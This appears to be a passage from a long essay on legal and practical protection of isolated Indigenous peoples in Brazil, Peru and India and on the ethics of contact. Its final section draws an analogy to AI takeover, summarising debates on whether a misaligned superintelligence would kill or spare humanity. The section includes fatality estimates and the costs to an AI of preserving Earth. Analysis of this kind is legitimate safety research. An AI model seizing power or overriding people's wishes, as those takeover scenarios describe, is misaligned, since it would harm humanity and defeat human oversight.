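In June 2022 APIB filed ADPF 991, which dealt with the expiring orders. That November Justice Edson Fachin ordered Funai to keep renewing every use restriction before it expired, until demarcation was complete. He also required a plan for protecting isolated peoples' land, with a timetable and funding. A government that let an order lapse through inaction would now be disobeying the Supreme Court. But the ruling came three weeks after Bolsonaro lost the election, so it has not yet been tested under a government that wants to ignore it.

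### Law 14.701 and the date in 1988

Congress tried to weaken protection openly. For years, farm organisations had argued that Indigenous peoples should be able to claim only land that they occupied on 5 October 1988, the day the constitution took effect, or that they were then fighting for on the ground or in court. Brazilians call this the *marco temporal*, or time limit. Supporters say that farmers with apparently valid titles need to know that the state won't take their land decades later. Some of these farmers bought their land in good faith from the state itself.

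The rule would be nearly impossible for isolated peoples to meet. Funai first found camps of the Kawahiva in 1999, and nobody could testify to where they had been in 1988. The bill also excluded land that a people had left before 1988, whatever the cause, so a group that had fled a massacre would lose its claim to the land it had fled.

The Supreme Court rejected the time limit in September 2023. The Senate passed the bill anyway, on the day the court settled the wording of its ruling. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva vetoed all or part of 24 of the bill's 33 articles, according to Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2023). In December Congress overrode most of the vetoes, and the bill became Law 14.701.

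One of the vetoed articles, Article 28, said that contact with isolated peoples should be avoided except to give medical aid or to assist state action of "public utility", a term that in Brazilian law can cover roads, dams and power lines. An amendment in the records of Brazil's Federal Senate proposed to limit contact to medical emergencies, under a specific federal plan and through state agents, on the grounds that the article would let private organisations make contact. As originally written, the article could have brought back the practice of officials making contact to clear the way for a road, which killed so many of the Panará.

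The contact clause never became law. The government vetoed it, arguing that the constitution implied a policy of no contact, and Congress let the veto stand, Congresso em Foco reported. Congress also gave up a clause that would have let the state take back some Indigenous land for other uses. Both concessions were part of a deal between the government and the opposition. The farm caucus then had 374 of the 594 members of Congress, so it could probably have won these votes too. But it fought hardest for the time limit, which affected far more farmland, and was willing to give up the right to contact a few dozen small groups.

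The law that remained still had serious consequences for isolated peoples. The restored articles in Senado Federal's *Lei nº 14.701, de 20 de outubro de 2023* (2023) allowed non-Indigenous occupants to use land without limits until demarcation was finished and the state had paid them for their improvements, although the whole purpose of a use restriction is to limit outsiders before demarcation. Another article allowed military bases and strategic roads without consulting the Indigenous people affected.

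In December 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court (STF, 2025) again struck down the time limit, along with the ban on enlarging demarcated territories and the permission to build without consultation. It found that the state had broken its duty to finish all demarcations within five years of the 1988 constitution and gave the authorities 180 days to carry out a list of measures. But it struck out only two subsidiary paragraphs of the article on occupants and kept the main sentence, which is hard to reconcile with Fachin's order to keep use restrictions in force.

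The court also allowed the state to build roads and install equipment on Indigenous land if it gives specific reasons and consults the community first. Nobody can consult an isolated people without making contact. A careful judge would conclude that this rules out roads through their land, but a ministry in a hurry to build could decide that the consultation requirement doesn't apply.

The Indigenist Missionary Council, a Catholic organisation known as Cimi, thinks the ruling will slow demarcation further. Cimi's *Nota Técnica* (2026) notes that some occupants may stay until the state has compensated them, and that almost three years after the court first promised compensation there was still no procedure for paying it. Appeals are under way. Borges (2026), in *Fachin faz ‘seguro jurídico’ em julgamento do marco temporal*, reported that Fachin, by now the court's president, had interrupted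 them so that the court could consider a related case on evictions at the same time. Crítica's *STF julga recursos contra partes da decisão que anulou marco temporal* (2026) reports that voting resumed online on 7 August. It was suspended again a week later when a justice asked for more time, according to Brasil de Fato's *STF suspende julgamento de recursos sobre o Marco Temporal* (2026). No decision appears to have followed.

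So the time limit is not in force in late 2026, though other parts of Law 14.701 are. Supporters of the limit are now trying to write the 1988 date into the constitution. In December 2025 the Senate approved an amendment that would do this and sent it to the lower house. An amendment needs three-fifths of each house, or 308 deputies and 49 senators. In 2023 the farm caucus listed 324 deputies and 50 senators as members, though they don't all vote together.

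### Peru and India

In Peru, opponents of the reserves have tried to review old ones and block new ones. In 2022 Jorge Morante, a congressman from the Amazonian region of Loreto, introduced a bill to reassess the existing reserves and give regional governments more power over them. Loreto's government and business groups said the evidence that isolated peoples existed was weak and that reserves kept a very poor region from developing. A congressional committee shelved the bill in June 2023, after protests from Indigenous organisations at home and abroad. Legislators returned to the idea in 2025.

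On 5 September 2025 a Peruvian government commission voted eight to five against creating the Yavarí Mirim reserve, which Indigenous organisations had requested some twenty years earlier. The reserve would have covered about 1.2 million hectares of Loreto, across the border from Brazil's Javari Valley. Logging concessions overlap with the area, and the regional government opposed the plan. Peru had officially recognised in 2018 that isolated peoples lived there, though Law 28736 still required a second study to fix the boundaries. Because the state had already accepted that these peoples existed, its refusal to close their land is harder to excuse than if it had doubted the evidence.

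India is making an exception on Great Nicobar for a project it considers strategically important. The island lies close to the shipping lane into the Strait of Malacca. The government wants a container port there because most Indian cargo that changes ships now does so in foreign ports such as Colombo and Singapore. It also wants a stronger military presence near a route that the Chinese navy uses. The plan, which also includes an airport, a power station and a town, would cover about 166 of the island's roughly 910 square kilometres. The population, which included 229 Shompen in the 2011 census, could rise from about 8,000 to 350,000.

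The government says that the project will displace no Shompen. It plans to remove about 73 square kilometres from the tribal reserve and add about 77 elsewhere, so the reserve will officially grow slightly. But hunter-gatherers can't easily exchange one forest for another, and the extra land won't protect them from the infections of 350,000 new neighbours. In 2024, 39 genocide scholars wrote to the Indian president that the project would be a death sentence for the Shompen. The local council of the Nicobarese, the island's other Indigenous people, withdrew its consent in 2022. India's environmental tribunal declined to stop the project in 2023 and again in February 2026, citing its strategic importance the second time.

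India had already cancelled one nature reserve on the site, the wildlife sanctuary at Galathea Bay, in January 2021 to make room for the port. Giant leatherback turtles nest at the bay.

### Rollbacks of nature reserves

Governments fairly often withdraw protection from nature reserves. In *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (2019), Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues searched legal records and found 3,749 cases, in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018, in which governments had loosened a reserve's rules, shrunk it or abolished it. Governments removed protection from 519,857 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Spain, and loosened the rules on another 1,659,972. About 62% of the changes were connected with industrial-scale extraction or development, such as mining, oil and large infrastructure.

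That percentage counts legal changes, not hectares, so a small boundary adjustment for a road counts as much as the loss of a whole park. About 78% of the changes came after 2000, partly because records improved and governments had more reserves to cut. But the study omits any loss of protection that happens without a legal act, such as when all of a reserve's rangers lose their jobs.

The largest collapse of a single national reserve network took place in the Soviet Union. In August 1951 Stalin's government cut the number of zapovedniks, the country's strict reserves, from 128 to 40 and their total area by 89%, from 12.6 million hectares to about 1.4 million. The historian Douglas Weiner, in *A Little Corner of Freedom* (1999), describes a long campaign by forestry officials who wanted the timber and argued that the reserves kept useful land out of the economy. Scientists had defended the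 network for years and later helped to rebuild it, but Nikita Khrushchev's government cut it again in 1961.

Protections have moved back and forth even in the United States, which has courts, elections and a free press. In April 2025 President Donald Trump opened about a million square kilometres of a marine reserve in the central Pacific to commercial fishing, arguing that the ban hurt American fishermen. That area was almost two-thirds as large as the total area where Golden Kroner and colleagues had found loosened rules worldwide. In August a federal judge in Hawaii blocked the fishing because officials had skipped the required rule-making. In June 2025 the Justice Department published an opinion that a president may abolish national monuments created by earlier presidents, reversing its 1938 view. The government also began to repeal a 2001 rule against road building in some 45 million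 acres of national forest, saying roads would help fight fires and supply timber.

Barack Obama created the Northeast Canyons reserve, off New England, in 2016. Donald Trump allowed commercial fishing there in 2020, Joe Biden banned it in 2021, and Trump allowed it again in February 2026. Wilderness areas under the 1964 Wilderness Act have had much steadier protection, because only Congress can remove it. But the government can still cut staff without changing the law. The National Parks Conservation Association, a campaign group, calculated that the National Park Service lost 24% of its permanent employees in the first half of 2025.

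### What made protection hold

Brazil's constitutional protection of Indigenous land did not stop invaders from clearing 18,700 hectares of Ituna-Itatá. But the constitution did help to stop the contact clause, and it twice gave the Supreme Court a reason to reject the time limit. It also voids private titles to Indigenous land, however long the invader has been there, so when a government that wanted to remove the invaders from Ituna-Itatá took office in 2023, it could still legally recover the land. Ecuador's constitution did less for the peoples of Yasuní, because its national-interest exception allowed drilling to go ahead.

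Courts were most useful when they ordered something officials could do with a signature. A judge got Funai to renew the Ituna-Itatá order within weeks. Judges had far less success removing invaders, which takes police, helicopters and months of work by a government that is reluctant to do it. Courts can also agree with the government, as the Indian tribunal did.

Funai's specialist staff found the signs of the group at Ituna-Itatá and kept looking for more after their superiors lost interest, which made it harder to deny that the group existed. However, the president appoints the head of Funai, who can replace unit chiefs and hold back reports. Bruno Pereira lost his post in 2019, soon after a successful operation against illegal miners. Having their own expert staff did not save the Soviet reserves either.

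Pressure from outside government has a mixed record. It helped to shelve Morante's bill in Peru, and the Instituto Socioambiental credits it with the six-month renewal at Ituna-Itatá. Withholding foreign money was less effective. Norway and Germany stopped paying into Brazil's Amazon Fund in August 2019 because of Bolsonaro's environmental policies, but deforestation kept rising and reached about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021, the most in fifteen years. The sums were small compared with what ranchers and land grabbers hoped to gain.

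The biggest improvement at Ituna-Itatá came from an election. The law and the courts had preserved the territory's legal status until then, and the new government was willing to enforce it. All of these safeguards depend on the stronger society being divided, so that a judge can overrule a minister or a new president can reverse what the last one did. The isolated people could not have influenced the outcome. A single superintelligence might have no such divisions, and humanity would then have nobody to appeal to if the AI changed its mind.

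A later government can restore a boundary, but it can't bring back people who died while it wasn't in force. Funai still lists the Igarapé Ipiaçava group as under study, so outsiders don't know whether the group survived the invasion.

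## Contact for the isolated people's own good

Some opponents of the no-contact policy, unlike ranchers, miners and oil companies, want nothing from isolated peoples. They argue that leaving them alone is cruel because small groups are dying out in the forest and outsiders with doctors could save them. Brazil's rules already allow contact when a group won't survive without it, so the two sides mostly disagree about how often that is the case and who may decide.

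### The case for controlled contact

*Protecting isolated tribes* (Walker and Hill, 2015), a one-page editorial in *Science*, argued for controlled contact, meaning planned contact by a prepared team with medical care. Robert Walker had been tracking isolated villages by satellite. Kim Hill had worked with hunter-gatherers for nearly 30 years, including people who had recently left isolation.

Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* summarises their reasoning. Loggers, miners and drug smugglers are already driving isolated people from their homes, so contact will happen eventually, and a "leave them alone" policy only exposes them to the most harmful kinds of contact. Governments should instead send doctors and interpreters who bring plenty of food and are prepared to stay for at least a year.

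The journalist David Hill (2015) opposes the idea in *Scientists Must Let World's Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions*. He quotes the editorial's further claims that a team offering food and round-the-clock treatment could bring deaths down to "near zero", and that people would be unlikely to choose isolation if they knew that contact would not lead to massacre and enslavement.

The following year, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, turned the proposal into a rule.

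| | Population growing | Population not growing |
|---|---|---|
| Contact would be well organised | Leave alone, watch remotely | Make contact |
| Contact would be poorly organised | Leave alone, watch remotely | Improve protection and the contact plan |

This is more cautious than the editorial's critics sometimes suggest, because only one of the four cases calls for contact. If a group refuses a peaceful approach, Walker and his co-authors want governments to protect the group's land better instead.

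### Are the small groups dying out?

The rule depends on knowing whether a group is growing. The 2016 study followed eight groups for 10 to 14 years by measuring the clearings they made for villages and gardens. One group in the Brazilian state of Acre had about 50 hectares of cleared land, perhaps 400 people, and was clearly expanding. The other seven each had between 2.6 and 13.3 hectares, or roughly 23 to 120 people at nine people per hectare. None of the seven had grown much, and the study classed them all as critically endangered.

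A group this small can die out by chance. Most of the children in one generation may be boys, or all the possible marriage partners may be close relatives. Hamilton and colleagues put the minimum viable population in the Brazilian Amazon at about 100. The 2016 study gives 30 to 50 people as enough for a group that has made contact, presumably because its members can marry neighbours.

The measurements are too coarse to detect modest growth in the smallest groups. Each satellite pixel covers 0.09 hectares, and some groups cleared only about 0.4 hectares, or four to five pixels, a year. If such a group grew by 4% a year for 13 years, as fast as many peoples do after contact, it would end up clearing about seven pixels a year. A few cloudy images could hide that difference. Anyone applying the rule would then recommend contact for a group that was recovering without it.

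One group from the study shows how easily this could happen. An isolated Yanomami village was its "worst case example", because the inhabitants had abandoned it in late 2014 and gold miners were nearby. *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia*, a 2023 study also led by Walker, reports that the villagers had moved 13 kilometres and were planting large gardens. By 2020 they had two communal houses with a total of 23 sections, up from 16 in a single house.

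The large group in Acre had by then reached an estimated 500 to 1,000 people. Its cleared area had been expanding by 17% a year, much faster than a population can grow, so better access to steel tools may explain part of the increase. According to the 2023 study, this group's success gives "tentative empirical support" for no-contact policies. But the study also describes a Peruvian village of fewer than 50 people that had left no trace in the satellite data for five years, and it mentions reports of deadly clashes between miners and the isolated Yanomami. Walker's work therefore supports the view that small, solitary groups are in danger, but no longer the general claim that isolation can't last.

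### The replies

In *Isolated tribes*, a letter to *Science*, Feather (2015) answered that academics and governments have no right to decide the future of people who avoid contact with the rest of the world. He also expected loggers and oil companies to take over any programme of controlled contact, because contact would open up the land. Peru's official policy was to leave isolated peoples alone, yet it had let gas companies into about a third of the Yora people's reserve. Feather asked what Peru would do if its policy were to promote contact.

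According to David Hill, the editorial's only evidence for the claim that deaths could be "near zero" was four peaceful contacts between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s, one of them with the Yora. The Yora, also known as the Nahua, lost around half their people after contact in 1984. Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* calls the editorial's examples catastrophic.

David Hill also disputes that accidental meetings are the main danger. He thinks only one of the last five cases in which a new group in Peru entered lasting contact may have begun by accident. In the others, missionaries, loggers or energy companies had sought contact. A government can prevent much of this by refusing permits, which is easier than catching smugglers in the forest. He credits Indigenous federations and their allies with most of Peru's progress, including guard posts and the cancellation of oil and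 gas concessions that overlapped four reserves. The anthropologist John Bodley, whose letter appeared beside Feather's, notes that AIDESEP, the main Indigenous federation of the Peruvian Amazon, supports protecting isolated peoples' autonomy.

The critics also argue that a state too weak to keep loggers out of a forest may be too weak to run a medical mission there for a year. In 2014 Funai received 2.77 million reais for finding and protecting isolated groups, a fifth of what it had asked for. The Pulitzer Center reports that Funai had 15 of the 30 staffed posts and two of the 14 specialised field teams it said it needed. Walker and Hill could answer that a mission ends, whereas guards have to stay for ever. But newly contacted people need health care for decades, and their land still needs guarding.

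Funai's veterans had once made the argument for contact themselves. In *Isolados e ilhados*, Arisi and Milanez (2017) quote Possuelo's account of the choice officials used to face. They could do nothing and see a farm or a dam replace the group, or make contact and see half of the group or more die. Officials still face that choice where protection of the land fails.

### Contacts since 2014

Medical teams have attended several contacts in Brazil since 2014, so there is now some evidence about what modern care can do.

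| Contact | People | How it began | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinane group, June 2014 | 34 or 35 | They approached an Ashaninka village | Respiratory infection; no deaths reported |
| Korubo, from September 2014 | 16 to 21 | They met the Kanamari | Already had flu and malaria |
| Awá, December 2014 | 3 | They met settled Awá | Tuberculosis and severe malnutrition |
| Korubo, September–October 2015 | 21 | They met the Matis, under disputed circumstances | Respiratory illness, at first under control |
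| Korubo, March 2019 | 34 | Funai went to find them | In good health, according to Funai |

None of these contacts seems to have led to an epidemic like those that killed so many Panará and Arara, but the best-documented one came close. On 29 June 2014, seven men from the Xinane group met Funai staff at the Ashaninka village of Simpatia. The next day some of them were coughing, and they went back into the forest before a doctor arrived. Douglas Rodrigues, a physician, reached the area on 6 July and on 8 July found three of the men, all with fever. His team persuaded the seven to stay at an abandoned Funai base, away from their families, until they recovered. From 26 July the whole group came to the base for vaccinations.

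Rodrigues thought the virus was probably mild, and that influenza might have killed many. Even if all seven men were ill and each had a 10% chance of dying, the chance that all would survive was 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that the care was good. Funai and the health ministry had no official contingency plan at the time, and issued their joint order on such plans four years later.

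These cases also show that people can catch outsiders' diseases while still officially isolated. *Antes sós do que mal acompanhados* (Rodrigues, Albertoni and Mendonça, 2020) reports that members of the Xinane group described earlier deaths from gunshots and from an illness with fever and coughing, and that these deaths led them to seek contact. *Questões epidemiológicas e desafios no atendimento aos chamados povos isolados* (Reis and Albertoni, 2017) reports that one of the Awá women already had advanced lung damage, probably from repeated infections. Both reports support Walker and Hill's warning that people may be dying unseen, but they also support the pair's critics, because intruders had attacked the Xinane group and loggers had surrounded the Awá.

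In four of the five cases, the isolated people first met Indigenous neighbours, and government teams came afterwards. Such cases can show that a state should have doctors ready, but not that it should start contact itself. Only the 2019 expedition resembles Walker and Hill's proposal, and it had an unusual advantage because relatives of the isolated people came along to speak to them.

An older case may be the best evidence for controlled contact. A few years after the Arara disaster, Funai contacted 119 Parakanã, and only one died, of a snakebite. Wellington Figueiredo, who had seen the Arara epidemic, said the staff had learned from it. When Funai's sertanistas met in 1987, they knew of this success but still decided against routine contact.

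A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to know to settle the matter. Suppose that contact kills a share *m* of a group, while isolation carries a yearly chance *q* that the whole group dies. If contact removes that danger, it saves lives on average over ten years when

1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰ > *m*.

Contact is the better option once *q* exceeds about 1% with good care and *m* at 10%, or about 5% with poor care and *m* at 40%. Nobody can measure *q* to within a few percentage points for a group they have never met. Contact also doesn't remove the danger if loggers stay in the forest, and the formula leaves out what the people themselves want.

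### Missionaries

Many evangelical missionaries believe that Jesus told his followers to preach to every people, and that those who die without hearing the Gospel are lost for eternity. If that is true, leaving a people alone does them the greatest possible harm, and even the risk of an epidemic may seem worth taking. Missionaries also bring medicine and teach people to read. John Allen Chau, who died on North Sentinel, went there because he believed it would help the islanders.

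The New Tribes Mission, an American organisation with a Brazilian branch, made contact with the Zo'é people in the state of Pará between 1985 and 1987. Many Zo'é died of malaria and respiratory infections in the months that followed. Funai expelled the missionaries and set up its own health post. Two years after contact, all 34 adults whom researchers tested had antibodies to the most dangerous form of malaria. None had antibodies to measles, so an outbreak could still have devastated them.

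In February 2020 Bolsonaro's government appointed Ricardo Lopes Dias to run Funai's unit for isolated and recently contacted peoples. Lopes Dias, an anthropologist, had worked for the New Tribes Mission in the Javari Valley for about a decade. Funai had changed its rules before the appointment so that someone from outside the civil service could hold the post. Lopes Dias said he would respect the no-contact policy, but Indigenous organisations and federal prosecutors saw a conflict of interest. An appeals judge suspended him in May, a higher court reinstated him in June, and the government removed him in November.

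During the pandemic, prosecutors warned the unit against bringing a delegation into the Javari Valley without quarantine. The unit's head replied that he had cancelled the visit because the group couldn't stay for the required 14 days, according to Informe Manaus' *MPF recomenda que comitiva trazida por coordenação da Funai não entre em*.

A July 2020 law on Covid-19 let religious missions already on Indigenous land remain if the responsible health team approved. APIB and the Workers' Party challenged it in the Supreme Court. In September 2021 Justice Barroso ruled that outsiders, including missionaries, could not enter the land of isolated peoples, because of those peoples' right to life and health. The ruling was provisional and came during the pandemic, so it doesn't settle whether a healthy, vaccinated missionary has any claim to enter. Funai still restricts access under its ordinary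 powers, but how strictly depends on who runs it.

### How anyone can know what an isolated people wants

Isolated people block paths with crossed spears, shoot warning arrows and leave when strangers approach. These acts are good evidence that they don't want that particular visitor, but weaker evidence about whether they want any contact, because people who expect a raid will also shoot at a doctor. David Hill notes that these same groups sometimes trade or talk with outsiders, especially those whose language they understand. He takes this as a sign that they decide case by case and know what they are doing.

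Arisi and Milanez cite Philippe Hanna and colleagues, who argue that governments should reject any project that could affect an isolated group, since its avoidance of contact clearly shows that it would refuse consent. This reasoning works well for a dam, because few people would want a stranger's dam on their land. It works less well for antibiotics, which the group may never have heard of.

Walker and Hill rely on their interviews with people who had left isolation. The interviewees all said that fear of extermination and slavery had been the main reason they had stayed isolated, and that they had wanted tools, new ideas and other company. This is important testimony, but nobody could interview those who had died after contact or had gone back to the forest. Those interviewed may also have depended on outsiders for medicine and goods, which would make it awkward to say they regretted contact.

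Their fear was often justified. Somebody had shot at the Xinane group, and one man still had bullet scars on his back. Hiding from real gunmen isn't a mistake that better information would correct. In *Una política «a medio camino»*, Jabur (2021) agrees that the state should recognise the decision to stay isolated whatever the motives, partly because outsiders can usually only guess at those motives.

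In *No Contact*, by contrast, Malik (2011) thinks Brazil's policy treats modern life as a disease from which Indigenous people need protection, and he asks who made that decision for them. This is a fair challenge to anyone who values isolation for its own sake. But a group can end its isolation by walking to the nearest village, as the Xinane group did, whereas it can't undo a contact that others have forced on it. This difference favours waiting, unless the group is likely to die first.

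Nobody can ask isolated people whether they want contact without contacting them. Walker and Hill therefore have to guess what these people would choose with full information, and David Hill objects that the two anthropologists don't have full information either. Missionaries reason similarly when they assume that people would welcome the Gospel if they understood it. A stronger party can justify nearly anything by appealing to what others would want if they knew better, and some people fear that an AI could use this argument to justify remaking humans to suit its own values.

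Members of a group may also disagree with each other. The woman who pushed down a young man's arrow on North Sentinel evidently disagreed with him about the visitors. The three Awá who made contact in 2014 wanted different things. The young man married a woman from the settled village within days. The two older women spent months in a city hospital, couldn't tolerate the food, and found the village noisy. Jabur reports that they returned to the forest in 2017, and the other Awá let them go. One soon died. The other fled when loggers arrived shooting. Fire had destroyed the landmarks she knew, and months later villagers found her starving and took her back.

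### The Korubo and the Matis

In the Javari Valley, the Matis wanted a say in how Funai dealt with their isolated neighbours, the Korubo. Funai had contacted the Matis between 1976 and 1978, while it was helping the state oil company explore the area, and about two-thirds of them died. In 1996 some of the survivors went with Possuelo to contact a small Korubo group, because their language was the closest to Korubo. Some Matis are also descended from two Korubo girls whom Matis men abducted, probably in the 1930s.

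A larger Korubo group stayed isolated near the Coari river, where some older Matis had been born. In 2006 Matis families began planting gardens there, and they later built a village. Funai staff tried to dissuade them. The Matis radioed that isolated Korubo were appearing in their gardens and said they feared a clash. On 5 December 2014, Korubo men clubbed two Matis to death, one of them a health worker.

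The Matis asked Funai to mediate and wanted a meeting in Brasília, but the agency's leaders didn't receive them. Some Matis then took revenge. Funai preliminarily estimated that they killed 8 to 15 Korubo. In September and October 2015, Matis met 21 surviving Korubo in two groups. Carlos Travassos, who headed the unit for isolated peoples, said the Matis had forced the contact and seized children. The Matis disputed Funai's account. They entered the quarantine camp, and a doctor was among those injured in the conflict that followed.

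Funai described the killings as part of an old conflict between two peoples. Arisi and Milanez object that this leaves out the state, which had moved the Matis off the Coari, handed out the tools the two peoples quarrelled over, and ignored the warnings. They also argue that Funai can't represent people who, by staying isolated, refuse to be represented. In early 2016 Indigenous protesters occupied Funai's local office and demanded that its head resign.

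Arisi and Milanez wrote their article partly because the Matis had asked them to publicise their complaints, and it contains far more Matis testimony than Korubo. They argue convincingly that Funai should have listened to the Matis in 2014, when talks might have saved lives on both sides. The Matis had a right to be heard about gardens, boundaries and their own safety, but not to decide on contact for the Korubo. Travassos had a point when he said that one people's autonomy must never override another's.

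The Korubo contacted in 2015 later said they wanted to find the relatives they had left behind and warn them about the Matis, according to La Página's *Contactan por primera vez tribu indígena del Amazonas*. Their wish to warn their relatives supports Funai's claim that the 2015 contact was not friendly. It was also a reason for contact that came from the isolated people's own family.

Funai spent more than three years discussing the request. Its team of 30 set out on 3 March 2019 and spent nine days in quarantine before starting work in the forest. IHU Unisinos (2019) lists six Korubo, four Mayoruna, three Marubo and four Kanamari among the members, but no Matis.

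## Whether a superintelligence would leave humanity alone

Funai looked for the Korubo in 2019 because officials cared what happened to them, and it took along relatives who could ask them what they wanted. A misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with what its developers intended, might not care about people or ask what they want. Even if it did care, it might still do something to them that they would hate.

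### Christiano and Soares on kindness

*But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the case for pessimism about an AI that is indifferent to people. Such an AI could burn living things for energy, and it could get far more energy from the Sun. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. It would also have a motive to get rid of people, since they might build a second superintelligence that could become its rival. Soares answers the objection that humans keep cows alive by saying that humans don't yet know how to make anything better out of the same atoms. The number of horses fell steeply once people had cars, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. An AI that liked having people around would spare them too, but he thinks nobody knows how to build one.

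Paul Christiano, who once led a safety team at OpenAI, replied that Soares and his colleagues are much too sure that an AI takeover would kill everyone, though he gives roughly even odds that it would kill billions. His argument concerns very small amounts of what he calls kindness, meaning the share of its resources that an agent would spend on what existing weak agents want. He puts humanity's share above one millionth, and he understands MIRI to be about 90% certain that an AI's share would be below one trillionth. Because humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, he finds it strange to be that confident that AIs will be a million times less kind.

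Christiano estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and points out that people would spend more than that on many odd causes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. On the same scale, a millionth is $100 million a year. Funai's budget alone is about $130 million, so the treatment of isolated and other Indigenous peoples supports his estimate for humans. But people spend far more on things that weak agents would object to, such as slaughtering animals or digging gold out of Indigenous land. Christiano accepts that people kill cows to achieve other goals, and claims only that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

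Christiano also considers several reasons why humans might be unusually kind. One is that human kindness may be a side effect of caring for babies and relatives. He replies that developers select AIs for doing what people like, or for appearing kind, which could have similar side effects. He gives more weight to the argument that evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were much less intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter. If kindness were a handicap in that training, enough training would eventually make the AI unkind.

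Soares's main reply is that an AI could care about what a weak agent wants in many ways, and most would turn out badly for the agent. An AI might grant people's wishes in a way that only the most careful people would survive. It might try to satisfy a baby's preferences, but it isn't clear whether that includes letting the baby grow up. Soares says he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but he would rather spend it on fish that also learned the meaning of friendship, if he could. He expects an AI to have its own improvements in mind for humanity.

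Christiano thinks ordinary people are more sensible than this. If they were helping some creatures and the creatures hated it, they would try something else. Most would ask first, learn that the creatures didn't want to die, and so spare them.

In Brazil, Rondon's officials meant well but tried to turn Indigenous people into Brazilian workers, which is the kind of caring that Soares fears. In 1987 the sertanistas saw the harm their help had done and changed course, as Christiano would expect. Dozens of peoples disappeared in the 77 years before this correction. An AI that learned from its mistakes could likewise learn too late to save humanity.

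After the exchange, Soares took somewhat more seriously the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive but "warp" them, and he thought Christiano's argument supported at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, made a different objection. He thinks an AI's concern for existing people might not survive much reflection. Modern people spend little on the spirits that their ancestors thought made plants grow because they no longer believe in them, not because they have become callous. An AI might similarly conclude that "what humans want" was a confused idea. Christiano doubts that people who reflected for a long time would lose nearly all their concern for existing beings, but nobody has been able to test this.

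### What sparing humanity would cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calculated what it would cost an AI to leave the Earth its sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). By the time sunlight has travelled the distance *d* to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *r*, catches only what falls on a disc of area π*r*². Its share is therefore

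π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)² ≈ (6.4 × 10⁶ / 3 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of $170 billion, the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but the stranger shouldn't count on it.

Commenters objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. They also pointed out that humanity is asking to keep something it already has, and that someone who would never give a stranger $77 might still be unwilling to steal it from one. Yudkowsky was making the narrower point that being rich doesn't make anyone pay for a goal they don't share. This is hard to dispute, and Brazil's difficulty in finding 0.03% of its federal spending for Funai supports it. One commenter added that humanity might not be the only claimant, and that a superintelligence would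 have to give up much more if every earlier generation of AI models also wanted a planet.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates how much keeping people alive would delay an AI that wanted to fill space with its industry. Such an AI would start on Earth, and it would have to build more slowly to keep the planet habitable. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month. Any delay loses some distant galaxies, which are gradually moving out of reach, but this happens over billions of years, so a month's delay would lose very little. One month in ten billion years is about one part in 120 billion.

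Soares suggests that an AI might fear that people would build a rival superintelligence, in which case it would also have to guard them. In a comment on Soares's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that an AI society could provide several superintelligent police for every human being using far less than a trillionth of its resources. These police, he argued, could also look after people and control the technology around them.

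| What the stronger party does | Share of its resources |
|---|---|
| Brazil pays for Funai | about 1 in 3,000 of federal spending |
| Humanity helps weak agents (Christiano's minimum) | 1 in a million |
| An AI lets sunlight through to Earth (Yudkowsky) | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| An AI preserves the Earth (Greenblatt) | probably less than 1 in a billion |
| An AI keeps people only as uploads (Greenblatt) | perhaps 1 in a trillion |

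Uploads are working copies of people's minds that run on computers. As the last two rows show, leaving people alone takes more resources than some other ways of keeping them alive. An AI with only a slight preference for human survival might move people into a shelter and use the rest of the planet. Yudkowsky calculates that all human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Brazil did something similar when it flew the surviving Panará to the Xingu park and left their land to others.

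### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25% chance of killing everyone. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The notes are mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

He starts with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to prevent it. He gives an 85% chance that it would have at least a slight reason. The AI might care about people itself, or someone else might pay it to keep them alive. The payer could be an alien civilisation that the AI later met. It could also be a distant party that the AI never communicated with, if each side could predict what the other would do in return (philosophers call this acausal trade). He then allows a 20% chance that a slight reason wouldn't be enough, perhaps because the AI was impatient or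 was racing against others. This leaves

0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 70%

as the chance that people are safe from the expansion. He raises the figure slightly because the AI might care a good deal more than slightly, or might not want to expand quickly at all.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
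| The takeover itself | not given; about a quarter of people die on average | 5% |

The chances in the last column add up to about 25%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people who die is 25% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 50%.

In a later comment, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%. He also gave a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to use one part in ten billion of their resources to keep people alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would give them reason to, provided that they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. Much of his optimism therefore depends on others being willing to trade for human survival. Isolated peoples provide little evidence about this. The nearest example is Ecuador's offer to leave its oil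 in the ground if other countries paid, which very few did.

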